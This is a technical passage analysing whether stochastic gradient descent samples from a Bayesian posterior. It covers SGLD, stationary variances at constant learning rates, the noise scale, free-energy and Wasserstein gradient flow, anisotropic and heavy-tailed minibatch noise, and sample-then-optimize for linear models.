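which tends to zero with the learning rate. Suppose that $N = 50{,}000$, $B = 100$ and $c = 1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, minibatch noise has 25 times the variance of the injected noise. At 0.004 the two are equal, and at 0.00004 minibatch noise has 1% of the variance. An SGLD run therefore starts out much like SGD and gradually turns into Langevin dynamics. Welling and Teh advise collecting samples only once this ratio is far below 1 even in the direction where gradients vary most.

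Shrinking the step size also removes the slight error in the distribution that Langevin steps of finite size introduce. Standard samplers correct this error by checking each proposed move against the whole dataset and rejecting some. The rejection rate tends to zero with the step size, so SGLD skips the check.

The method mixes slowly. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/B$ steps, or one pass through the data, at the learning rate where sampling begins, and longer as the steps shrink further. They tested the method on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two peaks. After 10,000 passes with batches of one example, the samples approximated the posterior very accurately. In another test, logistic regression on a dataset of 32,561 examples, test accuracy levelled off in less than one pass. This second result is stronger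 evidence of fast optimisation than of sampling, since a run can reach good weights long before it has covered the posterior.

Singh and Jakob's course notes *MCMC* (2024) cover Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes Langevin methods such as SGLD. The notes draw the usual contrast between SGD, which looks for a single point that minimises the loss, and SGLD, which samples from the posterior. This contrast is fair when the learning rate decays, but at a constant learning rate SGD's own noise might have the same effect as the noise SGLD injects.

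### SGD with a constant learning rate

Take a single weight near a minimum at $w = 0$, where the loss is $aw^2/2$, and let the minibatch noise have variance $c/B$ wherever the weight is. An SGD step is then $w_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)w_t - \eta\xi_t$. Since the noise is independent of the current weight, the variance of the weight obeys

$$v_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)^2\,v_t + \frac{\eta^2c}{B}.$$

Setting $v_{t+1} = v_t$ gives the stationary variance,

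$$v = \frac{\eta c}{aB(2-\eta a)} \approx \frac{\eta c}{2aB},$$

where the approximation requires $\eta a$ to be small. With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-Naw^2/2}$, which is a Gaussian with variance $1/(Na)$. The two variances are equal when

$$\eta = \frac{2B}{Nc}.$$

The curvature cancels. This is also the learning rate at which $r = 1$, because minibatch noise then has exactly the variance of the noise that SGLD would inject. SGD therefore does not need any added noise.

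For $N = 50{,}000$, $B = 100$ and $a = c = 1$, the matching learning rate is 0.004 and the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The next table gives the stationary variance at three learning rates, using the small-step approximation. The last column gives the number of steps it takes for the influence of the starting point to shrink by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. One pass through the data takes 500 steps.

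| Learning rate | SGD variance ÷ posterior variance | SGLD variance ÷ posterior variance | Steps to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 2 | 250 |
| 0.00004 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 25,000 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD spreads out as widely as the posterior would if there were only 2,000 training examples. At a constant learning rate, SGLD is always too broad, as Mandt and colleagues also find, because minibatch noise adds to injected noise that was already sufficient. It is accurate only at low learning rates, where mixing is slow. With the right learning rate, SGD matches the posterior variance and mixes 100 times faster than SGLD does in the bottom row.

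However, practitioners choose the learning rate for speed and test accuracy, and usually lower it during training, so an ordinary run would match the posterior only by coincidence. Mixing can also be slow at the learning rate that does match. In a direction with curvature 0.001 instead of 1 and the same noise, the influence of the starting point takes 250,000 steps, or 500 passes through the data, to fade.

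### Many weights

With many weights, the variance becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $H$ be the Hessian at the minimum and $C$ the covariance of single-example gradients there. Mandt and colleagues show that

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C,$$

whereas the posterior covariance is $H^{-1}/N$. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, $\Sigma$ is proportional to $H^{-1}$ and one learning rate makes the two equal. Otherwise no learning rate does. The best compromise, in the sense of the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior, is $2B/(N\bar{c})$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of the noise variances of the individual weights. Momentum changes the scale of $\Sigma$ but not its shape, so at the common setting $\mu = 0.9$ the best learning rate is ten times lower.

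The compromise can be poor. If the model is correct and the dataset large, $C$ equals $H$ and the solution is $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}I$, so SGD spreads out equally in all directions, whatever the shape of the posterior. With two weights whose curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the posterior variances are $1/N$ and $100/N$, but SGD at its best learning rate gives both weights a variance of about $2/N$, which is twice the posterior variance for the first weight and a fiftieth of it for the second.

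One can repair this by multiplying each minibatch gradient by the matrix $\frac{2B}{N}C^{-1}$ instead of by a single learning rate. SGD then takes smaller steps in noisier directions. Its stationary distribution is exactly the posterior if the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance over the region that the run visits, the steps are small enough for a continuous process to describe SGD, and the loss in that region is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. $C$ must also have full rank, which means that there is noise in every direction.

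In the calculation with one weight, the quadratic loss and constant noise give the equation for $v_t$, and small steps justify the approximation. Whether the noise is Gaussian affects the shape of the distribution but not its variance. Overparameterised networks violate at least the last of the four assumptions, because the weights that fit the training data exactly form connected sets along which the loss has zero curvature.

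The quadratic assumption also limits "posterior" here to the part of the posterior inside one valley. The time a noisy process takes to leave a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a run may never sample the other valleys.

### Tests on regression models

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory with linear regression on data about wine quality (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and with logistic regression on images of skin (245,057 examples, 3 features). The covariance of the weights that SGD visited agreed very well with the theory's prediction, but this doesn't establish that it also agreed with the posterior covariance. The table gives their estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of SGD's weights and the posterior.

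| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, one learning rate per weight | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full noise matrix | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD, constant learning rate | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Fisher scoring, full noise matrix | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.005 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring is a sampler that uses both injected noise and the noise matrix, while black-box variational inference fits a simple distribution directly to the posterior. SGD with the full matrix came about as close to the posterior as Fisher scoring did, so the injected noise made little difference. Mandt and colleagues conclude that the matrix matters most. They ran SGLD at the highest stable learning rate, so it might have done better at lower rates.

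Ordinary SGD, in the first row, did badly on two of the three datasets, even at the learning rate that theory recommends. The experiments therefore support the theory of where SGD ends up much more than the idea that it samples from the posterior. The repair also doesn't scale to large networks. The small Inception network in the random-label experiments has 1.6 million weights, so its noise matrix would have about 2.7 trillion entries.

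Mandt and colleagues also found a way to get posterior samples without a matrix. Each sample is the average of the weights over a full pass through the data. These averages have approximately the posterior covariance, as long as $C = H$ and the learning rate is neither too high nor too low. For a single weight, the variance of an average over $N/B$ steps is about $c/(a^2N)$, which equals $1/(Na)$ when $c = a$. On artificial data that met the assumptions, with 10 weights and 10,000 examples, the averages closely reproduced the posterior covariance.

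Averaging the weights across SGD steps is an old optimisation technique, and no method that uses minibatch gradients alone estimates the minimum more efficiently in the long run. Mandt and colleagues argue from this that no such method can produce more than about one independent posterior sample per pass through the data. If one could, averaging its samples would estimate the minimum more efficiently than weight averaging does.

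### The noise scale

Smith and Le compared SGD with Langevin dynamics throughout training and not only near a minimum. They treat SGD as noisy descent on the summed loss, $NL(w)$, and find that the covariance of the noise per unit of time is $g\,C(w)$, where

$$g = \eta\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right) \approx \frac{\eta N}{B}.$$

They call $g$ the noise scale. If $C(w)$ were $c$ times the identity matrix everywhere, SGD with small steps would be Langevin dynamics on the summed loss at temperature $gc/2$. The posterior has a temperature of 1 on this scale. In the model with one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a noise scale of 50 and so a temperature of 25, the same factor as in the table of variances.

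"A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent" uses the noise scale $g$ to predict the best batch size. It argues that noise drives the weights out of minima that hold little posterior mass, but too much noise keeps them from reaching a low loss. Test accuracy should therefore be highest at some intermediate value of $g$. If that value stays fixed, the best batch size is proportional to $\eta N$, the learning rate times the training set size, and with momentum coefficient $\mu$ also to $1/(1-\mu)$.

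Smith and Le's evidence comes from a network with one hidden layer of 800 ReLU units, trained on MNIST without regularisation. They used only 1,000 images in most runs so that they could include full-batch training. With a learning rate of 1 and momentum of 0.9, test accuracy after 10,000 steps was highest at an intermediate batch size, and training failed at batch sizes below about 10. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. It was also proportional to the size of the training set above about 20,000 images, and it closely followed the predicted rule for momentum. Above a learning rate of about 3, accuracy fell even at the best batch size. They attribute this to steps too large for the continuous approximation.

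This is good evidence that the ratio $\eta N/B$ controls the outcome for this network, but weak evidence of posterior sampling. The rules for batch size would hold whatever the best temperature was, and Smith and Le did not test whether it was the posterior's temperature. The gradient penalty from finite steps would produce the same dependence on the learning rate, because its minibatch part is proportional to $\eta/B$. It could also explain the dependence on $N$, if larger datasets need proportionally less regularisation. In Smith and Le's experiments, ordinary weight decay greatly reduced the advantage of small batches, as one would expect if noise acts as a regulariser that other regularisers can replace. The split-step experiment of Smith and colleagues, described earlier, is also evidence against temperature as the whole explanation.

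### Sampling as descent over distributions

The contrast between optimising and sampling is less sharp than it looks, because Langevin dynamics is itself a form of steepest descent. It descends on a function of the whole distribution of the weights, the free energy

$$F(p) = \int L(w)\,p(w)\,dw + T\int p(w)\log p(w)\,dw.$$

This is the expected loss minus $T$ times the entropy, which measures how widely the distribution spreads. A distribution concentrated on the minimum has the lowest expected loss but very low entropy. Substituting $L = -T\log p_T - T\log Z$ shows that $F(p)$ equals $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $p_T$, plus a constant. The stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics, $p_T$, therefore has the lowest free energy.

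Physicists already knew that the free energy never rises under the Fokker–Planck equation. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998) proved in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation* that it falls as steeply as possible. Steepness depends on the measure of distance, and they used the Wasserstein distance. If a density is a pile of sand, the squared Wasserstein distance $d(p,q)^2$ is the smallest average squared distance the grains have to travel to turn pile $p$ into pile $q$.

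Their construction proceeds in steps of length $h$. Given the density $p_{k-1}$, the next one is

$$p_k = \arg\min_p\left\{\tfrac12\,d(p_{k-1},p)^2 + h\,F(p)\right\}.$$

An optimiser that chooses $w_k$ to minimise $\tfrac12\|w - w_{k-1}\|^2 + \eta L(w)$ makes the same kind of trade-off between distance and progress, and for small $\eta$ its step is almost exactly a gradient descent step. Jordan and colleagues proved that, as $h$ tends to zero, the sequence of densities converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. The theorem requires a smooth, non-negative loss that satisfies $\|\nabla L\| \le C(L + 1)$ for some constant $C$. It doesn't require a stationary distribution to exist. Kerrigan, in his notes *The JKO Scheme*, loosely describes the result as gradient flow of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

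The case of one weight with loss $aw^2/2$ makes this concrete. If the weight starts with a Gaussian distribution, it keeps one, with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Up to a constant, the free energy is

$$F = \frac{a}{2}(m^2+s^2) - T\log s.$$

The squared Wasserstein distance between two such Gaussians is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. Steepest descent is therefore ordinary gradient flow on the pair $(m, s)$:

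$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -am, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -as + \frac{T}{s}.$$

These are exactly the equations for the mean and standard deviation under Langevin dynamics. The mean converges to the minimum, and $s^2$ converges to $T/a$, which is the posterior variance when $T = 1/N$. The loss along an individual run keeps fluctuating, but the free energy of the distribution only falls.

In this exact sense a sampler is also an optimiser, but it optimises a distribution instead of a setting of the weights. The two kinds of optimisation have different goals. The three-setting model from the discussion of Bayes' rule shows the difference when $T = 1$ and the loss is the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood. Always returning the third setting minimises the loss but gives a free energy of 1.83, while exact posterior sampling gives 1.22. At $T = 0$ the entropy term disappears, so the free energy is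 just the expected loss and the two goals are the same.

Tuning SGD's learning rate to match the posterior is a restricted version of the same minimisation. For one weight, each learning rate gives a stationary distribution with a different variance, and a learning rate of $2B/(Nc)$ gives the one with the lowest free energy at $T = 1/N$. The person tuning the learning rate carries out that search, not SGD. The theorem of Jordan and colleagues applies to a run of SGD only to the extent that its minibatch noise resembles Langevin noise, which is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights.

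## How minibatch noise differs from a sampler's noise

Langevin noise is Gaussian and has the same strength in every direction and at every setting of the weights. SGD behaves like Langevin dynamics if minibatch noise has these properties, the steps are small, and the run lasts long enough to reach its stationary distribution. Of these conditions, equal noise strength fails most clearly in neural networks, and whether the noise is Gaussian matters least.

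### Equal noise in every direction

The noise covariance $C(w)$ combines the gradients of $N$ examples, so the noise acts in at most $N$ independent directions. For the small Inception network in the random-label experiments, trained on 50,000 images, that is at most 3% of all directions. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured the covariance for small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, and the noise strength varied widely among the directions in which the noise acted.

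A sampler needs noise in every direction it has to explore. In the linear model with two weights and one training example with input $(1,1)$, SGD never changes the difference between the weights, whereas Langevin noise would make it change randomly. The starting point therefore fixes a difference that a sampler would draw at random. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) makes the related point that continuous models of SGD must reproduce the specific shape of its noise, especially on a fixed training set, where the noise is strongly degenerate.

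If the noise reaches every direction but with unequal strength, a stationary distribution can exist without being the one that Langevin dynamics would have. Chaudhari and Soatto write its density as

$$p(w) \propto e^{-\Phi(w)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\eta}{2B},$$

and call $\Phi$ the potential. They prove that $\Phi$ matches the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere. In their continuous model of SGD, training steadily lowers a free energy, the expected value of $\Phi$ minus $T$ times the entropy. They conclude that SGD does perform Bayesian inference of an approximate kind, with a flat prior, but for a loss other than the one whose gradients it uses.

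The potential $\Phi$ and the loss can differ greatly, as in the two-weight case from the discussion of Mandt and colleagues' theory, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. SGD spreads equally in both directions, so $\Phi = \tfrac12(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, while the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1^2 + 0.01\,w_2^2)$. Moving the second weight away from the minimum raises the potential 100 times as much as it raises the loss.

The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because $\Phi$ is defined as the logarithm of the stationary density, up to sign and scale, and any random process of this kind moves closer to its stationary distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\Phi$ counts as a target only if one can work it out before the run. Chaudhari and Soatto show that the gradient and the noise covariance determine it. Near a minimum, Mandt and colleagues' equation for the covariance of the weights gives an explicit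 formula for $\Phi$, but nobody has one for a whole deep network.

### Cycles at stationarity

Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate. In Langevin dynamics, the downhill flow of probability and the spreading flow cancel at every point. But a distribution is stationary as long as as much probability enters each region as leaves it, so probability can also rotate steadily without changing the distribution.

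If two weights have curvatures 1 and 3 and the noise always pushes both by the same amount, their stationary distribution is a tilted ellipse, and runs that pass through a given point move, on average, around the ellipse. At a learning rate of 0.1, a full turn would take about 36 steps. But the influence of an earlier position fades by a factor of $e$ within about 10 steps, so no single run traces the ellipse, and the record of either weight alone would show no periodicity. There is no circulation when the noise covariance equals the Hessian, even though $\Phi$ still differs from the loss.

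Chaudhari and Soatto go further and claim that the most likely paths of SGD in deep networks are closed loops. Their derivation assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the part of the force that $\Phi$ doesn't account for has zero divergence, so that it only circulates probability. To look for loops, they trained a small fully connected network for 100,000 epochs on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and discarded the first 1,000 epochs. The weights remained correlated over very long intervals. Their movements had an excess of low frequencies, though no sharp peaks, and the norm of the full gradient fell by only a factor of about three.

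These measurements rule out fast jitter around a minimum, in which the weights soon lose correlation with their earlier values, but they are weak evidence for cycles. Slow movement along nearly flat directions also keeps weights correlated for a long time, and a network that is still descending the loss also drifts slowly. Chaudhari and Soatto's illustration of a run that circles a saddle point also doesn't settle whether SGD cycles. They added the rotation by hand, with equal noise in both directions, and the resulting force is not the gradient of any loss.

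### Constant noise

Chaudhari and Soatto also compared the noise at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and they treat it as constant because the sets of variances were almost indistinguishable. However, the variances could stay the same while their directions change. The noise also has to vanish at any minimum that all examples share, so it cannot be constant near an exact fit.

Models with noise that changes during training can approximate SGD reasonably well. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) simulated a continuous process whose noise strength was proportional to the training loss, using steps a tenth the size of SGD's. With one constant fitted per setting, the simulation qualitatively matched SGD's training loss, test loss and feature sparsity. Recent theory, such as *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), also lets the noise covariance depend on the weights.

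Noise that varies with the weights changes what a run samples even where the loss is flat. If the loss is flat along a stretch of one weight's values, the stationary density of SGD with small steps is proportional to $1/D(w)$ there, where $D(w)$ is the noise variance at $w$. If the variance is four times higher in one half of the stretch than in the other, the weight spends only 20% of its time in the noisier half, because its steps there are longer and it leaves sooner. A posterior with a flat prior would give each half 50%. SGD's noise therefore favours weights at which the examples' gradients agree, as the minibatch penalty does, and a posterior has no counterpart to this effect.

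### Gaussian noise

A minibatch gradient is an average over examples, so by the central limit theorem one might expect its noise to be roughly Gaussian when batches are large. Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed instead that the noise follows an $\alpha$-stable distribution. This distribution is Gaussian at $\alpha = 2$, but for smaller $\alpha$ its density falls off only like $1/|x|^{\alpha+1}$, its variance is infinite, and a continuous-time process driven by it makes sudden jumps. A jump can carry the weights over a barrier in one move, so the time to leave a valley depends mainly on its width and much less on the height of the barrier. This gave a new explanation for why SGD might end up in wide valleys. A longer study, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural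 Networks* (2019), reported heavy tails in every configuration tested, even with larger minibatches.

Minibatch noise can't have infinite variance on a finite training set. At any given setting of the weights, only finitely many minibatches exist, so the noise has a largest possible value. Its tails could still be heavy over a wide range, but the measurements are also in doubt. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, prove that the method used to detect heavy tails can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. They also cite an objection by Xie and colleagues that the experiments relied on strong assumptions about the noise. One general way such an error can arise is by pooling numbers with different variances. If half of a set of numbers comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard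 deviation 10, the mixture has much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the exact shape of the noise matters. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and another with full gradients plus Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as minibatch noise. Both reached about 89% test accuracy, so the shape of the noise beyond its covariance seems to have little effect on accuracy. They did not compare the full distributions of the weights, which could still differ in their tails.

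### Small steps

A continuous process approximates SGD well when the steps are small enough. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves this in a weak sense, for averages over many runs rather than individual paths. Over a fixed stretch of training, the difference between the two processes in the average of any suitably smooth function of the weights shrinks with the learning rate. Li and colleagues point out that the proof needs unrealistically small learning rates, and that checking the approximation by direct simulation would need the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny step.

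Li and colleagues' solution is a computationally efficient algorithm that lies between SGD and the continuous process. It divides the learning rate by a number $l$, takes $l$ times as many steps, and increases the noise to compensate. Each step combines the gradients of two independent minibatches with weights $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{2l-1})$ and $\tfrac12(1-\sqrt{2l-1})$. At $l = 1$ the weights are 1 and 0, which is ordinary SGD. At $l = 5$ they are 2 and −1. These still sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but the noise covariance is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ times as large. Five such steps add about as much variance as one step of SGD at the original learning rate. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the continuous process as $l$ grows.

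On image classification with standard settings, test accuracy stayed the same as $l$ increased. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* ran the same kind of test on Adam with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Up to $l = 8$, the gradient size and total noise variance stayed close to those of the ordinary run. These results support the continuous approximation for practical training, but they don't support posterior sampling, because the continuous process keeps SGD's noise covariance. That covariance is unequal across directions and depends on the weights, so the process's stationary distribution isn't the posterior either.

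For networks with normalisation layers, Li and colleagues show that the continuous approximation holds only if noise dominates the full gradient once training has reached equilibrium. Large batches can violate this condition. They also construct an example in which the approximation fails but scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size still works perfectly. The batch-size rules that Smith and Le confirmed are therefore not evidence that SGD follows a continuous process.

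Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, avoid the approximation by working with the discrete steps directly. They regard SGD as a deterministic descent on a loss that changes at every step, because the minibatch changes. For one weight $\theta$, let $D(\theta)$ be the variance of the minibatch gradient and $p_n$ the density after $n$ steps. Their discrete Fokker–Planck equation is

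$$p_{n+1} = p_n + \eta\,(p_n L')' + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\big(D + (L')^2\big)\,p_n\Big)'' + O(\eta^3),$$

where primes are derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The Langevin version lacks the term with $(L')^2$, even though it keeps the term with $D$, which has the same order in $\eta$.

A model with one weight shows the consequence. Each minibatch has the loss $G\theta + \tfrac12 H\theta^2$, where the slope $G$ has mean 0 and variance $d$, and the curvature $H$ has mean $\lambda$ and variance $\Gamma$. Both are Gaussian and independent of each other. An SGD step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta H$ and subtracts $\eta G$, so once the mean of $\theta$ has reached zero, its variance obeys

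$$v_{n+1} = \big((1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2\Gamma\big)\,v_n + \eta^2 d.$$

With a mean curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, this becomes $v_{n+1} = (0.25 + 0.25\,\Gamma)\,v_n + 0.25\,d$. Under the Langevin model, the long-run variance is $\eta d/(2\lambda - \eta\Gamma)$, which is $0.5\,d/(2 - 0.5\,\Gamma)$ here.

| Variance of the curvature, $\Gamma$ | Factor on the variance per step | Long-run variance, SGD | Long-run variance, Langevin model |
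|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33$d$ | 0.25$d$ |
| 2 | 0.75 | $d$ | 0.5$d$ |
| 3.5 | 1.125 | grows without limit | 2$d$ |

In the last row, SGD diverges in the sense that its variance grows by at least 12.5% per step, while the Langevin model predicts a stable state. Most individual runs don't diverge, because a typical step shrinks the weight (the geometric mean of $|1-\eta H|$ is about 0.57). The variance grows because the weight becomes very large in rare runs. Random curvature can therefore produce heavy-tailed weights even when the noise in each minibatch's slope and curvature is Gaussian.

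Ignashin and colleagues show that adding the missing term to the Langevin model restores the correct variances. The size of the correction depends on the product of learning rate and curvature. At a learning rate of 0.01, this product is small in the toy model, so the correction hardly matters, but it can be large in networks. The researchers started 50 SGD runs from one checkpoint of a transformer with 6.6 million weights, trained on WikiText-2, and measured the variance in the 20 sharpest directions, where curvatures ranged from 46.5 to 55.8. At a learning rate of 0.001, the Langevin and discrete predictions agreed within 3%. At 0.01, the Langevin prediction was about 23% too low. The product is about 0.5 at that learning rate, and the toy model without curvature noise gives a 25% shortfall for that value.

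The variance was also roughly the same in all 20 directions, as the theory predicts when noise is proportional to curvature. A posterior would have less variance where curvature is higher. The curvatures in this test differed by only 20%, so the test can't sharply distinguish the two patterns.

### Reaching a stationary state

In nearly flat directions, the weights may not settle during a run. Ignashin and colleagues tested this on two models small enough to compute the whole Hessian. One was a network with 386 weights trained on MNIST, from which they started 1,000 runs at the same reference point. The other was a transformer with 960 weights, trained on Shakespeare's text to shift each letter by one place in the alphabet. Most curvatures in both models were close to zero. The variance levelled off in sharp directions but kept growing in nearly flat ones, roughly in proportion to the number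 of steps, as the theory predicts. In their larger transformer they could measure only the sharp directions, so the evidence for this growth comes only from the two small models.

Langevin dynamics would also keep spreading along a flat direction, so the growth alone does not distinguish the two processes. It does show that a run can be far from stationary in most directions while appearing stationary in a few. If a direction has slight positive curvature, the variance along it eventually levels off, but this may take far longer than training lasts.

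The theory assumes that minibatches are sampled with replacement, but most training code goes through the data in shuffled order. If the gradients barely change over an epoch, the deviations of the minibatch gradients from the full gradient add up to almost zero over that epoch, so very little random drift accumulates. When Ignashin and colleagues trained the MNIST network both ways, sampling without replacement greatly reduced the variance between runs and left the average path almost unchanged. Much of the spreading in flat directions may therefore be absent from ordinary training.

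SGD may also drift systematically along flat directions instead of wandering. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes work with a continuous model in which the noise covariance follows the Hessian. In that model, SGD drifts along a connected set of minima towards a lower Hessian trace, as it does with label noise.

### Loss against entropy

A weaker claim is that SGD trades training loss against the entropy of its weights, at a temperature set by the learning rate. This doesn't require equal noise or an exact posterior. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* by measuring loss and entropy in convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128, about 4,100 passes through the data. The small network had 8 channels and couldn't fit all the training data, while the large one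 had 64 and could. Normalisation layers made the networks scale-invariant, so only the direction of the weight vector affected the output. The researchers therefore fixed the vector's length at 1 to keep the effective learning rate constant.

For each learning rate, they recorded the average loss $U$ at the end and estimated the entropy $S$ from the distances between 1,000 successive weight vectors. They then looked for a temperature $T$ at which $U - TS$ was lower for that learning rate than for any other. This temperature is the slope $dU/dS$. In the small network, such a temperature existed over a broad range of learning rates and rose steadily with the learning rate. The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. Below that range, its loss and entropy kept falling and the temperature decayed towards zero, so SGD was only minimising the loss.

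Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise, which persists at the best weights of the small network and vanishes at an exact fit. In the large network, the noise was still shrinking, but more slowly than the full gradient (roughly as the gradient to the power 0.78). They couldn't tell whether the noise would disappear, because finding out would take an impractical number of steps.

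The test compares each distribution only with those that SGD produced at other learning rates. In effect, it checks whether loss and entropy rise together, and whether each further unit of entropy adds more loss than the last. A distribution can pass this test and still be far from the one with the lowest free energy. In the two-weight case with curvatures 1 and 0.01, SGD gives both weights a variance $v$ proportional to the learning rate. The average loss is $0.505\,v$ and the entropy is $\log v$ plus a constant, so the measured temperature is $0.505\,v$ and rises with the learning rate, as the claim requires. But at that temperature, the distribution with the lowest free energy has variances of $0.505\,v$ and $50.5\,v$.

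A follow-up paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), adds weight decay and lets the length of the weight vector change. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the stationary density is proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At a fixed learning rate, $T$ is proportional to the square root of the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient, so the learning rate alone does not determine the temperature. For real networks, the paper replaces the loss with Chaudhari and Soatto's potential. This potential is unknown, so the paper cannot test directly whether SGD minimises the resulting free energy.

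It tests two consequences instead, using a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10. The length of the weight vector should grow as the fourth root of the learning rate divided by the weight decay, and it did, except when both were large. The second test concerns how entropy responds to each setting. With $d$ weights and weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$, the theory requires

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial \log\lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2},$$

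and the smoothed measurements agreed within about 3%. The agreement is impressive for such a noisy quantity, but the equation doesn't depend on free energy being minimised. It follows from the formula for the length alone if the distribution of directions depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. The experiments also found that the noise variance, which the theory treats as fixed, changed with this product.

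### What one long run samples from

A single run of SGD at a constant learning rate can sample from a distribution, but generally not from the posterior. If gradient noise persists and the run lasts long enough, the weights follow a stationary distribution that depends on the loss, the noise covariance, the learning rate and the batch size. Larger steps and smaller batches broaden this distribution, so temperature reasonably describes its overall width. However, its shape generally differs from the posterior's, and tuning the learning rate cannot correct this.

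An overparameterised network trained with small steps may end up with no such spread, because the noise fades near an exact fit. The first sampling claim therefore holds in the restricted setting for which Mandt and colleagues derived it, a single valley with suitable or corrected noise, but it does not describe how deep networks are ordinarily trained.

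## Random starting weights and the posterior over functions

The second sampling claim is that many training runs, each started from fresh random weights, find functions with the frequencies given by the posterior. The prior here is the distribution of starting weights. If the posterior gives one function twice the probability of another, twice as many runs should end at it. The claim doesn't depend on minibatch noise, so the difficulties with that noise don't count against it.

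### A case in which gradient descent samples exactly

In the earlier linear model with two weights and one training example, every pair with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the example exactly. Gradient descent brings the sum to 1 and leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ at its starting value. If both starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the final difference across many runs is therefore Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

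If the target contains no noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to weights that fit the example exactly. The sum and difference of the weights are independent under the prior, so given that the sum is 1, the difference is also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Each run of gradient descent therefore returns an exact, independent draw from the posterior. For the new input $(1,0)$, the predictions of different runs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Training from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the example, which always predicts the mean.

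The argument works for any linear regression in which the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variances. Training fixes the part of the weights in the span of the training inputs and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, and conditioning on the data does the same to the prior. Mingard and colleagues credit this result to a 2017 workshop paper by Matthews and colleagues, who called the procedure "sample-then-optimize".

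Gradient descent matches the posterior only if the starting variances are equal. Suppose that $w_1$ starts with variance 1 and $w_2$ with variance 4. Gradient descent still leaves the difference unchanged, so after training it has mean 0 and variance 5. But the sum and the difference now have covariance $1 - 4 = -3$, so conditioning on the example changes the distribution of the difference. Its posterior mean is $-3/5 = -0.6$, and its posterior variance is $5 - 9/5 = 3.2$. For the input $(1,0)$, gradient descent predicts 0.5 on average, while the posterior mean is 0.2.

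*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a general formula for turning a prior draw $w_0$ into a posterior draw. For noiseless targets $y$, it becomes

$$w = w_0 + A^{-1}\Phi^{\top}\left(\Phi A^{-1}\Phi^{\top}\right)^{-1}(y - \Phi w_0),$$

where each row of $\Phi$ is a training input and $A^{-1}$ is the prior covariance. In the example, this formula corrects $w_1$ by one fifth of the starting error and $w_2$ by four fifths, because the weight with the larger prior variance is more likely to be the one that is far off. Gradient descent corrects each by half. Giving $w_2$ four times the learning rate of $w_1$ would make the sampling exact again.

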